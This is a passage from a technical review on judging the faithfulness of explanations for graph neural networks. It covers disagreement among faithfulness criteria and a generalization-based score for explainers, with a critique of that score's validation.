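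Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that much of the disagreement is not measurement error. They call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they put the same two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that each pair among three common criteria, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness (their name for the necessity score), is rank-non-equivalent. For example, in the molecule with two NO<sub>2</sub> groups, sufficiency ranks one whole group above a bond from each, while necessity ranks them the other way round.

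Their analysis covers explanations of all kinds of models. It describes a criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The graph tests differ in the same ways:

| Test | Altered graphs | Response measured | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fid- | The explanation alone | Fall in the class probability | One comparison |
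| Robust Fid- | The explanation and about 90% of the other edges | Fall in the class probability | Average |
| OAR | The explanation and most of the other edges | Class probability | Average weighted by realism |
| EST | The explanation and any part of the rest | Any change in the output | Largest change |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful to the model" does not settle these choices, so the tester has to justify them by what the explanation is for. Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which lists the principal reasons. The legal rules and the form of the notice support some choices in one bank's proposed procedure and leave others open. For the molecule, a chemist who wants to remove the mutagenic effect needs to know about both groups, but one group is enough for a chemist who only wants to know whether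 the model recognized a familiar warning sign.

This approach avoids the circularity because it never treats a motif as the right answer, but it offers no replacement experiment. It can help a tester decide which altered graphs are relevant, though the model's output on those graphs may still be unreliable. It also leaves out tests that retrain the model.

### Judging explanations by generalization

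A proposal from February 2026, *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judges an explainer by whether its explanations help a new GNN cope with unfamiliar data. The researchers take the connected subgraph that occurs most often in an explainer's output and mark every matching node as important. They train a new GNN with a penalty for responding to the other nodes, then test it on graphs that differ in some property, such as molecular weight. With P for balanced accuracy on those graphs, the score is

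$$\mathrm{EGS}=\frac{P_{\text{guided}}-P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}}\times 100\%$$

A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 gives a score of 5%. The experiments covered two artificial and two molecular datasets, four architectures and eight explainers, and required training 11,200 models.

To check the score, the researchers guided GNNs with planted motifs and with annotations by chemists. For one architecture, all 32 results in their main comparison were positive, from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each figure is the best of three test sets, so if guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, it would still be positive seven times in eight. Even then, 32 positive results would be unlikely, but the smallest ones mean little. With a GIN, the chemists' annotations lowered accuracy in two of the four splits of one molecular dataset.

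Many explainers scored exactly zero on the dataset with planted triangles, for a reason that has little to do with their quality. Their most common subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty applied to nothing and the new GNN trained as usual.

Validating the score still relies on motifs and annotations. This is legitimate for the artificial data, because the researchers want to know what determines the label and they made the motif determine it. But an explainer that correctly reported a shortcut used by the original GNN would probably get a low score, because a new GNN guided towards the same shortcut should do badly once the data change.
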